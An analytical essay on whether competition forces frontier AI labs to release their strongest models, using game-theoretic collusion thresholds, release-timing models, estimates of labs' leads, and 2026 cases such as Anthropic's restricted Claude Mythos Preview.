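The sizes of the payoffs now matter as well as their order. The same formula gives a threshold of only 0.35 for the payoffs in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI. A player who breaks cooperation gets 7 more in that round and 13 less in every later round.

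If a breach goes unpunished for two rounds, the lab that commits it earns 7 twice before its payoff falls to 4. The condition becomes $\delta^2 \geq 2/3$, or $\delta$ of at least about 0.82. Punishment could be delayed like this if the other lab failed to notice the breach, or noticed but lacked the chips to serve customers with its own model.

Neither threshold looks hard to meet. If a lab discounts the future only because money now is worth more than money later, a weight of 2/3 corresponds to an interest rate of 50% per round, and 0.82 to about 22%. A round lasts months, and no healthy company faces interest rates like that. But an agreement depends on its least patient member, and a lab that urgently needs to impress investors, as OpenAI may with its large losses, could put much less weight on the next round than a lab with plenty of cash.

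A bigger threat to the agreement is that the next round may not matter. Suppose that in each round there is a chance $\rho$ that one of the labs makes a breakthrough that puts the other out of contention. Keeping the agreement does not change that chance, so it only makes the future rewards of cooperation less likely to arrive. The condition becomes

$$\delta(1-\rho) \geq \frac{2}{3}.$$

If the chance of a breakthrough is 20%, $\delta$ has to be at least 0.83, and if the chance is above one third, no amount of patience is enough. A lab that expects to gain a decisive lead soon therefore has little future cooperation to lose, and so does a rival that expects to be left behind. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the game ends as soon as one player deploys artificial general intelligence, so the loser has no later round in which to retaliate. The winner is expected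 to take almost the entire market.

Even patient labs may not withhold, because both labs releasing in every round is always an equilibrium too. If each lab expects the other to release, it has no reason to withhold. The labs first have to settle on the better equilibrium, perhaps through public pledges.

They could also take turns. In each round one lab releases and earns 7 while the other withholds and earns 3, and in the next round they swap. Each averages 5, the same as under joint withholding. The lab whose turn it is to release has no temptation to do anything else. The other could release as well, but it would gain only 1 and lose its own turn. Its condition is

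$$3 + 7\delta \geq 4 + 4\delta,$$

so a weight of 1/3 is enough. In this example taking turns is easier to sustain than joint withholding, and it would look from outside much like labs leapfrogging one another. Customers would always have one lab's newest model.

### More labs, and outsiders

With more than two labs, each has more customers to win by breaking an agreement. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, derive the textbook condition for $n$ equal firms that keep prices high without a formal agreement:

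$$\delta \geq 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.75 for four and 0.8 for five. The firms make identical products at the same cost, share the profit equally, discount future profit at the same rate and expect to compete indefinitely. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, after which every firm sells at cost and earns nothing.

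Several of these assumptions fit AI labs badly. Labs' models differ, a lab that releases alone does not win every customer, and labs still earn something when all of them release. In the two-lab example, these departures from the assumptions reduce the reward for breaking the agreement but also make the punishment milder. The milder punishment matters more, so the threshold there is 2/3 rather than 1/2. The formula is therefore more reliable for showing that agreements get harder with each added member than for estimating how patient three or four labs would have to be.

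Ivaldi and colleagues also find that agreements weaken when newcomers can enter the market, and developers of open-weight models could be such newcomers. Suppose that in each future round there is a probability $\mu$ that an outsider sells a comparable model, in which case both labs release and earn 4. The two-lab threshold then rises from 2/3 to $2/(3-\mu)$, which is 0.8 if an outsider appears half the time. If an outsider appears every time, the labs cannot sustain joint withholding. Rapid growth in demand helps an agreement by making future profits larger than today's, but it also attracts newcomers.

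Agreements are also harder to keep when decisions are rare and large. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government has bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among suppliers. With fewer and larger contracts, each supplier had more to gain from undercutting the others, and the others had to wait longer to retaliate. Releasing a new frontier model is closer to a bulk contract than to a daily price change.

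### Policing an agreement on release

Rival labs see a public release immediately, and they can buy access to the model and test it themselves. This matters because the 0.82 threshold allows for undetected breaches. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, likewise finds that voluntary commitments can sustain a delay if they are public and breaches are detectable.

The rival can also respond quickly, because it has a finished model of its own. Suppose it releases that model after a fraction $f$ of the round has passed. The lab that broke the agreement earns at the higher rate of 7 only until then, so its payoff for the round is

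$$7f+4(1-f)=4+3f.$$

This is no more than 5 if $f$ is at most one third. If a round lasts six months and the rival can respond within two, a lab gains nothing by breaking the agreement even once, so the agreement holds even if neither lab cares about later rounds. A withheld model that is ready for sale therefore deters the other lab from breaking the agreement. The deterrent is weaker if customers who switch in those two months stay with their new supplier, or if the rival still has months of safety testing to do.

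An agreement on training would be much harder to police. A lab can train a model in its own data centers without announcing it, and rivals may learn of it only when the lab releases something months later. Even then, they cannot easily tell whether the lab broke the agreement or found a more efficient method. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a similar problem among firms that see only their own sales. A firm that suddenly sells nothing does not know whether a rival has undercut it or demand has fallen. The firms therefore have to fight some price wars when no one has cheated, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished. Ivaldi and colleagues consider collusion over research and development very unlikely, because it is hard to monitor and its results are uncertain and slow to appear.

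Some breaches of an agreement on release would be hard to detect or classify. A lab could confidentially give a few large customers the withheld model, sell software that the model wrote, or improve its public model step by step until it was nearly as good as the withheld one. Ivaldi and colleagues note that firms with varied products may struggle to agree on what counts as cheating, such as whether a promise not to cut prices also rules out improving quality. Labs would have to agree on a capability limit for public models and a way to measure it.

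An agreement on release also leaves each lab free to use its best model to build the next one. Even an agreement that is easy to police can break down if this research brings a decisive lead within reach.

### Waiting when a model may be unsafe

The worked example assumes that each lab knows what its model is worth, but in practice a lab may not know whether its model is safe to sell, and waiting gives it time to find out. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies the choice between releasing and waiting with two equal firms and two periods.

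Each firm has a model that is unsafe with probability $\lambda$. A safe model earns 1 per period if only one firm sells, and the firms split the market equally if both do. An unsafe model causes a catastrophe in the period it goes on sale. A sole seller pays $L$ in liability, though the harm to society may be greater. The firm then withdraws the model.

A firm can release in the first period or wait. If it waits, it runs a beta test, which detects an unsafe model with probability $\beta$ and never flags a safe one. Only that firm learns the result. It also sees whether a rival's released model has caused a catastrophe. This is evidence about its own model, because firms build their models in similar ways and the models' risks are therefore correlated, to a degree $\rho$ between 0 and 1.

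A firm that waits risks losing market share. If one firm releases first and its model proves safe, it keeps a share $k$ of the market, more than half, when the other enters in the second period. Choi and colleagues attribute this first-mover advantage to user data, the cost of switching suppliers, and the use of better models to build the next ones.

They concentrate on the case in which an immediate release loses money on average:

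$$E_s = (1-\lambda) - \lambda L < 0.$$

Unless this condition holds, both firms would release immediately. It can hold even when the model will probably be safe. If a catastrophe costs the firm 99 times what a safe model earns in a period, any risk above 1% is enough. Choi and colleagues also assume that the test is good enough for firms to rely on, so if both have waited, each releases in the second period unless its test finds a problem.

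The simplest case is a perfect test, with $\beta=1$. Early release then teaches the firms nothing that the test would not, and together they earn most by both waiting. But each is tempted to go first. The expected gain from doing so is

$$E_p = \delta(1-\lambda)(1-\lambda+\rho\lambda)\left(k-\tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is again the weight on the second period. The two middle factors together give the probability that both models are safe, because only then do the firms end up competing for the same customers. The cost of going first is the expected loss, $|E_s|$. It falls to half of that if the rival releases too, because each then serves half the market and bears half the liability. This leads to three outcomes:

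- If $E_p$ is greater than $|E_s|$, each firm releases early whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.
- If $E_p$ lies between half of $|E_s|$ and the whole of it, each firm releases early only if it expects the other to. Both releasing and both waiting are equilibria, though both firms earn more by waiting. They call the early release a race driven by fear of missing out.
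- If $E_p$ is less than half of $|E_s|$, both firms wait.

A larger first-mover advantage and a higher correlation both raise $E_p$. If the models are similar, a firm whose own model is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too, so it has more reason to secure customers before the rival does.

The table applies the paper's formulas to three cases, with $L=1$ and both periods weighted equally. Payoffs are percentages of what a sole seller of a safe model earns in one period.

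| Case | Both release early | Release alone | Wait alone | Both wait | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test, identical risks, $\lambda=0.55$, $k=0.8$ | 17.5 | 26.0 | 9.0 | 22.5 | Both release |
| Perfect test, independent risks, $\lambda=0.55$, $k=0.8$ | 29.9 | 31.0 | 28.8 | 34.9 | Both release, or both wait |
| Test detects 80% of unsafe models, identical risks, $\lambda=0.59$, $k=0.6$ | 11.5 | 6.6 | 16.4 | 9.9 | Both wait |

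With a perfect test and identical risks, the two firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. When the risks are independent, the game is a stag hunt, so the firms could avoid the race if each were confident that the other would wait.

Competition has the opposite effect with the imperfect test. Because the risks are identical, one firm's release serves as a perfect safety test of the other's model, and a firm that waits gets this test without taking the risk of releasing first. Both firms therefore wait and each gets 9.9, although each would get 11.5 if both released. For slightly lower risks (with these values, $\lambda$ between about 0.55 and 0.57), exactly one firm releases and the other learns from it.

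Choi and colleagues then allow both the test and the correlation to be imperfect, again with $L=1$ and equal weights. Early release now loses money once $\lambda$ exceeds one half. Competition can cause a race to the bottom just above that level, but at higher risks it can make firms wait too long. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.73, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or coordinate. (This assumes that firms choose the more profitable equilibrium when there are two. Fear of missing out makes races more common.) A better test does not always make a race less likely. If a firm learns more from its own test than it would from its rival's experience, it gains no information by letting the rival go first, and the rival's release makes it more willing to release too.

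Firms can also have a reason to wait even if they learn nothing from each other. If their risks are independent and releasing first brings little advantage, a firm may wait in the hope that its rival's model will fail and leave it the whole market.

Qi finds an even stronger race when labs can choose any release date. Each lab's model improves with time, and the first lab to release gets the larger market share. Qi concludes that both labs release at the same moment, well before a lab without rivals would. But under the paper's own payoffs, a lab that expects its rival to release at that moment does better by letting the rival go first and releasing a better model later. The more natural result is that one lab releases early and the other late, as in the game of chicken.

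Both papers leave out the main reason a lab might withhold a model, which is to use it for its own research. In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that waits earns nothing in the first period. It doesn't sell an older model or use its new one for research. Choi and colleagues recognize that a lab with better internal models can build the next version faster, but they count this among the advantages of releasing first, even though a lab can have it without releasing anything.

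Adding even a modest value for internal use changes their results. In the first case in the table, a firm gains 3.5 by releasing early if its rival waits and 8.5 if its rival releases. If withholding the model produced research worth more than 3.5, both firms waiting would become a second equilibrium. If the research were worth more than 8.5, each firm would wait whatever its rival did. The first-mover advantage might also shrink, because a lab that spent the first period on research could enter the second with a better model than its rival's. With a perfect test and no first-mover advantage, $E_p$ is zero and neither firm releases early.

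The two-period model also cannot represent a lab that withholds permanently. A firm can wait only one period, then releases if it believes its AI is safe enough, and there is no later round in which a rival could retaliate. The two-period model explains why labs might delay a release for testing much better than why they might keep a safe and profitable AI for themselves.

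## How large a lead lets a lab ignore its rivals

In the games above, both labs had comparable models, as premise 1 of the argument from competition requires. A lab that is well ahead can withhold more, because it only has to match its rivals' best released model. If its rivals release everything they have, the gap between its best model and its best released model can be about as large as its lead.

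The gap can be somewhat larger if customers are slow to switch. Let $L$ be the lead in months, and let $S$ be the number of months by which the lab's public model can trail its rivals' before many customers leave. The largest gap the lab can withhold, in months of progress, is then

$$W = L + S.$$

If a lab has a three-month lead over its rivals and its customers tolerate a one-month lag behind them, it can keep its public model four months behind its internal one. Anthropic's customers probably tolerate some lag, since its revenue kept growing in the third quarter of 2026 while its models compared poorly with OpenAI's.

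### How much capability a lead is worth

METR measures AI progress by models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, double every 3.6 months. At that rate, a lab with a lead of $m$ months has a model with $2^{m/3.6}$ times the time horizon of its rivals' best model. The best public models reach about 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, so the table also shows what a leader could withhold if its rivals sold a model with a 27-hour time horizon.

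| Lead | Factor in time horizon | Horizon of the withheld model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 33 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 48 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 58 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 272 hours |

The ratio between the leader's time horizon and a rival's is more reliable than either horizon in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so a three-month lead would mean a horizon about 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as the rival's. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

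Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The irregularity is mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, so it should matter less for current models.

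A lead may matter much less on everyday work than the table suggests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same model, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, many customers would hardly notice that a rival was three months ahead. That would make withholding easier, but the leader would also gain less from its better internal model.

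### How a lead grows

A leader can use its withheld model to build the next one. Suppose this makes its research 1.2 times as fast as its rivals'. In a year it makes 14.4 months of progress at their pace while they make 12, so a three-month lead grows to 5.4 months, a factor of about 2.8 in time horizon. More generally, a lead of $L_0$ becomes

$$L(t) = L_0 + (s-1)\,t$$

after $t$ months, where $s$ is the leader's speed relative to its rivals'. The leader can match every rival release along the way, so its customers would see no sign that the gap was growing.

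Rivals have internal models too, and if every lab's research doubles in speed, $s$ is still 1. The leader can use its model whether or not it sells it, so withholding raises $s$ only if it denies rivals a useful tool or frees chips for the leader's experiments.

An $s$ of 1.2 is quite hard to reach. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that AI progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, doubling the overall pace requires them to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Better algorithms take researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. By the same reasoning, an $s$ of 1.2 requires algorithms to improve 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, and researchers to be 1.7 to 2 times as productive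 as those at rival labs. Cotra adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labor has to keep growing to hold the new pace.

If all labs speed up, the gap in capability between them can widen even when the gap in time stays the same. If horizons doubled every 1.8 months and the rival still followed three months behind, the leader's horizon would be 3.2 times the rival's instead of 1.8 times.

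### Research acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence on how much AI speeds up a lab's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

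METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI uses to summarize a model's overall ability. Scores on Anthropic's version have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

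METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025 (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the things METR saw but could not describe. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. One would expect this from a lab protecting its lead, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check METR's main conclusion.

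METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and a rough calculation puts Anthropic's speed advantage over its rivals well below a doubling. Suppose AI raised Anthropic's pace steadily over the year from 1 to 1.8, which is 80% of the way to a doubling. A rival on the same path three months behind would now be at 1.6, so $s$ would be 1.8/1.6, or about 1.13. At that rate, a three-month lead would grow to about 4.5 months after a year, compared with 5.4 months if $s$ were 1.2. An $s$ of 1.2 would require Anthropic to be four and a half months ahead already.

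### How a lead shrinks

Theft could end a lead almost at once, since a rival that stole the leader's weights would need only the chips to run them. Distillation is a smaller threat to a leader that withholds its best model, because a rival gains little from training on the outputs of a public model that only matches its own. Weaker developers can still benefit from doing so.

Ideas also spread without anyone copying a model, which may explain some of what METR found. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount, but not until late 2025. OpenAI dominated the frontier for a while before Anthropic caught up. Anthropic's acceleration could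 be the same advance arriving about a year later.

This weakens METR's estimate that AI is responsible for most of the speed-up, though METR saw evidence that was not available to nostalgebraist. If both speed-ups came from reasoning models, OpenAI's advantage from a major discovery lasted about a year. In that case, a lead based on one idea could let a lab delay releasing a model for a long time, but not keep it internal permanently.

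Limited computing power could also stop a lead from growing, because even the best model needs chips for its experiments. Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that a doubling of speed without a matching rise in computing power rules out the strongest versions of this objection, but he thinks computing power could still become a bottleneck later. In that case $s$ would fall back toward 1, and the leader would keep its lead without extending it.

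### How far ahead the leading labs are

OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models are very close in capability. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its own index and Astra at 57. Parekh gave the two companies equal scores in late November.

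Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 was equivalent to roughly one or two months of progress, judging by Epoch AI's data. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points and four months, or two points a month. But OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about one point a month. Astra's lead may not have been real, because the scores are uncertain by more than two points. Epoch AI's confidence interval for GPT-5.5, for example, runs from about 155 to 166.

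Which lab leads also depends on the subject. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led OpenAI's Astra by 167 to 164 on software engineering, while Astra set a record in mathematics. A lab can therefore withhold more in the subjects where it leads. OpenAI could have withheld some of Astra's mathematical ability without losing its lead, but any delay in programming would have left it further behind Anthropic.

Google seems to be further back. Its Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, 8 points below Opus 5.5 and only 4 above the best model from an open-weight developer. There is no good way to convert these points to months, so Google's lag could be anything from a few weeks to several months.

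All these scores compare public models, so a lab cannot work out its lead from them if its rivals also withhold. Suppose labs A and B sell equally capable models, and A's internal model is five months ahead of both. A leads by five months if B has released everything it has, but by only one month if B is holding back four months of progress. In the second case, B could leave A's public model four months behind with a single release.

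A lab that sees only a rival's public models can also misjudge how fast the rival is improving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI building better AI), argues that Anthropic's public models alone could look like one jump followed by progress at the old rate. The steady acceleration is visible only when METR adds internal models.

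Some of the gaps between withheld and public models in METR's data are small. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) points to two internal Anthropic models that share dates with public ones and differ from them by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Each pair may be versions of the same underlying model, so these gaps reveal little about the largest gap Anthropic has kept.

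Even a lab's view of its own speed is uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low. A lab can misjudge its own models even when it has all the data, so it must be much less sure about a competitor's.

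A lab can withhold a model without knowing how large its lead is, as long as the model is ready to release when a rival releases one. The risk is much greater for a lab that still has four months of safety work to do.

### Keeping a stronger model in reserve

A company with a large lead may have little to gain from selling a better product. The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a firm without existing profits to lose, because the monopolist's new product partly replaces its old one. Economists call this the replacement effect.

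Suppose a leading lab earns $5 billion a quarter from its public model and would earn $7 billion if it released its stronger internal one. The release would add only $2 billion, because most of the buyers are already its customers. A newcomer with the same model and no existing sales would gain up to $7 billion. If keeping the model internal is worth $3 billion to the leader, the leader will withhold it.

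Now suppose a rival releases a comparable model. The leader's old model would earn only $1 billion, while the stronger one would earn $5 billion even with competition. Releasing the stronger model therefore adds $4 billion, so the leader releases it. The value of internal use hasn't changed, but a release would no longer replace secure sales of the old model.

A model in reserve may also discourage rivals from entering the market. Suppose a newcomer has to spend $10 billion to train a model better than anything on sale. If the leader can release its reserve a month later, the newcomer can charge a premium for only one month. OpenAI's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $3.3 billion a month, so a newcomer with the same sales would recover only a third of its training cost in that month, before paying for the chips to serve customers. A newcomer that foresees this stays out.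 The reserve deters newcomers only if they believe it exists, so a lab has a reason to advertise a model it will not sell.

In a more extreme case, two labs could form a stable duopoly at the frontier. Everyone else would give up, because the two could cut prices or release a better model whenever a third lab came close. Both could then hold back large improvements for years.

The market in late 2026 only partly fits this picture. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on Artificial Analysis' index, and Parekh calls the frontier "a two-horse race". But other developers have not given up. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in August that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. By then Fireworks, which runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens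 (fragments of text) a day, twice the volume OpenAI's programming interface handled at the end of March.

Following close behind also costs much less than the $10 billion figure may suggest. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese lab Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power used for GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored within 2 points of it. A reserve may deter a company that needs to be first to make money, but it does little to deter one that can accept being second or third. Google can pay for its models from other income, and a government that distrusts foreign models has a reason to support its own developers whatever the state of the market.

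The two leaders are also competing with each other. OpenAI has been cutting prices, and each company can win customers from the other with a better model, so a release mostly replaces the rival's sales rather than its own. The replacement effect weakens a lab's incentive to release when it is far ahead, and neither seems to be. Unless both hold back, each can probably withhold only a month or two of progress, plus whatever delay its customers will tolerate.

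### The group's lead over outsiders

If all the leading closed labs withhold their best models, they only have to match the best model that anyone else releases, so their joint lead over outsiders limits how much they can withhold.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out on April 20, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. A model with a four-month lead has a time horizon about 2.2 times as long. If the closed labs stopped improving their public models, open-weight models would catch up in about four months. After that, the closed labs would have to match the pace of open-weight developers or lose customers.

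The lag may have grown since then. Artificial Analysis reported in October that the open-weight gap had widened from 3 points to 12. It was introducing a new version of its index at the time, one that gives 60% of its weight to private test sets or hidden answers. Developers cannot easily train for such tests, so the older version may have made open-weight models look better than they were. The 12-point figure also counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot did not publish its weights until November 4, so the gap to models that people could download in October was wider.

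These estimates exclude the closed labs' unreleased models. If those models are two months ahead of the public ones, a four-month public lead becomes a six-month joint lead, which corresponds to a factor of 3.2.

The joint lead is shorter if any strong closed lab stays outside the group. Meta's Muse Spark, which went on sale on April 8, 2026, scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that level two months earlier, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together led Meta by about two months, though they were further ahead of the open-weight developers.

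Joint withholding could also slow outsiders that rely on distilling the newest closed models, because they would have less to learn from. If their progress fell to 80% of the closed labs' pace, a four-month lead would grow to 6.4 months of closed-lab progress after a year, and the outsiders would need eight months to cover it. Legal restrictions on open-weight models could have a similar effect. But outsiders that do most of their own research would keep their pace, and the limit on joint withholding would stay near four months.

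## What labs withheld and released in 2025 and 2026

If competition forces labs to release their models, a lab with close rivals should withhold a finished model only briefly and start selling it soon after a rival sells something comparable. A long delay while a comparable rival model is on sale would be evidence against this argument, as would a growing gap between the models a lab has and the ones it sells. A delay of two or three months is possible even if the argument is right, because Anthropic and OpenAI can each hold back perhaps a month or two of progress, plus whatever lag their customers tolerate.

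Release timing can also be misleading evidence of competition. Two labs may release models within days of each other because they finished training at about the same time. A lab may delay because its safeguards are not ready or because it lacks the chips to serve customers. A lab's stated reasons, its prices and its release conditions help distinguish these causes from competition.

### Claude Mythos Preview

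Anthropic began withholding Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, when it announced the finished model and gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software. Staff had been using the model since February 24, but they started with an early version that Anthropic was still testing, so those six weeks were ordinary preparation. Some partners could use the model through cloud providers, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) dates Amazon's offer to April 7 as well.

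Anthropic's main stated reason for restricting Claude Mythos Preview was the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. According to the system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous models, did not require the restriction, and catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic therefore had no rule for when the restriction should end. In the announcement, quoted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said it did not plan to sell Mythos Preview to everyone but eventually wanted to offer models of that class widely, and that it expected similar abilities to spread before long.

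OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 16 days later. The table compares it with Mythos Preview and with Anthropic's and Google's public models at the time on three tests. Terminal-Bench measures how well a model completes complex command-line tasks, CyberGym how well it reproduces known software vulnerabilities, and SWE-Bench Pro how well it fixes real problems in software projects. The Mythos Preview scores are Anthropic's, as reported by two unofficial sites, claudefa.st and paath.pages.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview & Project Glasswing*. The rest come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

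| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 82.0% | 82.7% | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| CyberGym | 83.1% | 81.8% | 73.1% | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 77.8% | 58.6% | 64.3% | 54.2% |

Within 16 days of Anthropic's announcement, anyone could buy OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was comparable to Anthropic's announced model on command-line work. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.5 scored 19 points lower than that model, and also trailed Opus 4.7, which Anthropic was already selling. Google's model trailed the public models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the two tests for which OpenAI listed Google's score, so Google was putting little pressure on Anthropic.

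Despite the near tie on CyberGym, it is doubtful that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview at finding unknown flaws and exploiting them without help, the ability that made Anthropic hold its model back. CyberGym tests the easier task of reproducing known flaws, and GPT-5.4, the model that GPT-5.5 replaced, had already scored 79.0% on it, only about four points below Mythos Preview. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's cyber abilities "High", short of its top level, "Critical".

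Anthropic put Fable 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, on general sale on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), users would find Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's weights, comparable to the Preview or somewhat stronger. The public therefore got most of the Preview's abilities nine weeks after Anthropic announced it and fifteen weeks after the company's staff got access. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 went straight to the top of Artificial Analysis' index. So on general ability, Anthropic released a model of this class before any rival had forced it to.

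GPT-5.5 had been on sale for 47 days by then, and Anthropic seems to have hurried. It wrote in its launch post that it had tuned Fable 5's filters conservatively "to release the model both safely and quickly", and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. An outside bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak (a method that in effect switches off all the safeguards) in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test, and Anthropic released the model anyway, when a lab under no pressure could have spent another month on the filters.

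There are also reasons to doubt that GPT-5.5 prompted the release. Anthropic had said in April, before GPT-5.5 went on sale, that it would release such models once its safeguards were strong enough. It had tested automatic blocks on risky cybersecurity requests in Opus 4.7. It also released the top model on the index, when a weaker one could have matched GPT-5.5. Safety work probably explains why there was a delay at all. Competition may explain why the delay lasted only nine weeks, but so might a wish to earn money from the model.

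On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for everyone to comply. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned on June 30.

### What the delay cost Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue is only indirect evidence of what the delay cost. Because of the company's own delay and the government's order, customers could buy Fable 5 on only about four days of the second quarter. Yet revenue grew by roughly $6.8 billion that quarter, more than in the third, when Fable 5 was back on the market.

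Withholding Mythos Preview presumably did not help Anthropic's revenue, which might have grown even faster with the model on general sale, but revenue still more than doubled in three months. Benchmark scores suggest that many programmers had no reason to leave, because Opus 4.7, Anthropic's public model, was better than GPT-5.5 at fixing software. To compete, a lab only needs its public model to keep up with its rivals' public models, and Anthropic's did, at least in programming.

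Anthropic also might not have been able to serve many more customers. It charged partners $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, 2.5 times what it later charged for Fable 5. If the price reflected the cost of running the model, a general release in April would have been expensive or tightly rationed. Computing power was short even for the cheaper Fable 5, which Anthropic planned to include in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra for until it had more capacity. The shortage may have made waiting easier to accept, although Anthropic did not give it as a reason.

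The conditions on Fable 5 may have hurt Anthropic more than the delay did. To detect misuse, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic to models of this class, including traffic from business customers. Mowshowitz blamed the third-quarter slowdown partly on data retention.

### OpenAI's mathematics models

In the summer of 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Delaney and Acharya point out that OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August but did not plan to release the Olympiad model for months. Google DeepMind also reached gold-medal level, so OpenAI did not have a clear lead.

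OpenAI's delay of months, despite a close rival, is only weak evidence against the argument from competition. Very few customers pay for Olympiad proofs, so OpenAI had little business to lose, and premise 3 (that a rival's release takes customers, capital or staff) hardly applied. The model may also have been an experiment that needed much more work before anyone could sell it, in which case it was unfinished and OpenAI was not withholding it in the sense used here.

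The proofs of autumn 2026 are harder to dismiss, because they came from much stronger models and from both leading labs. Mills reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of results, and that a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of a "research" version of Claude that is not on sale. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open for more than 150 years.

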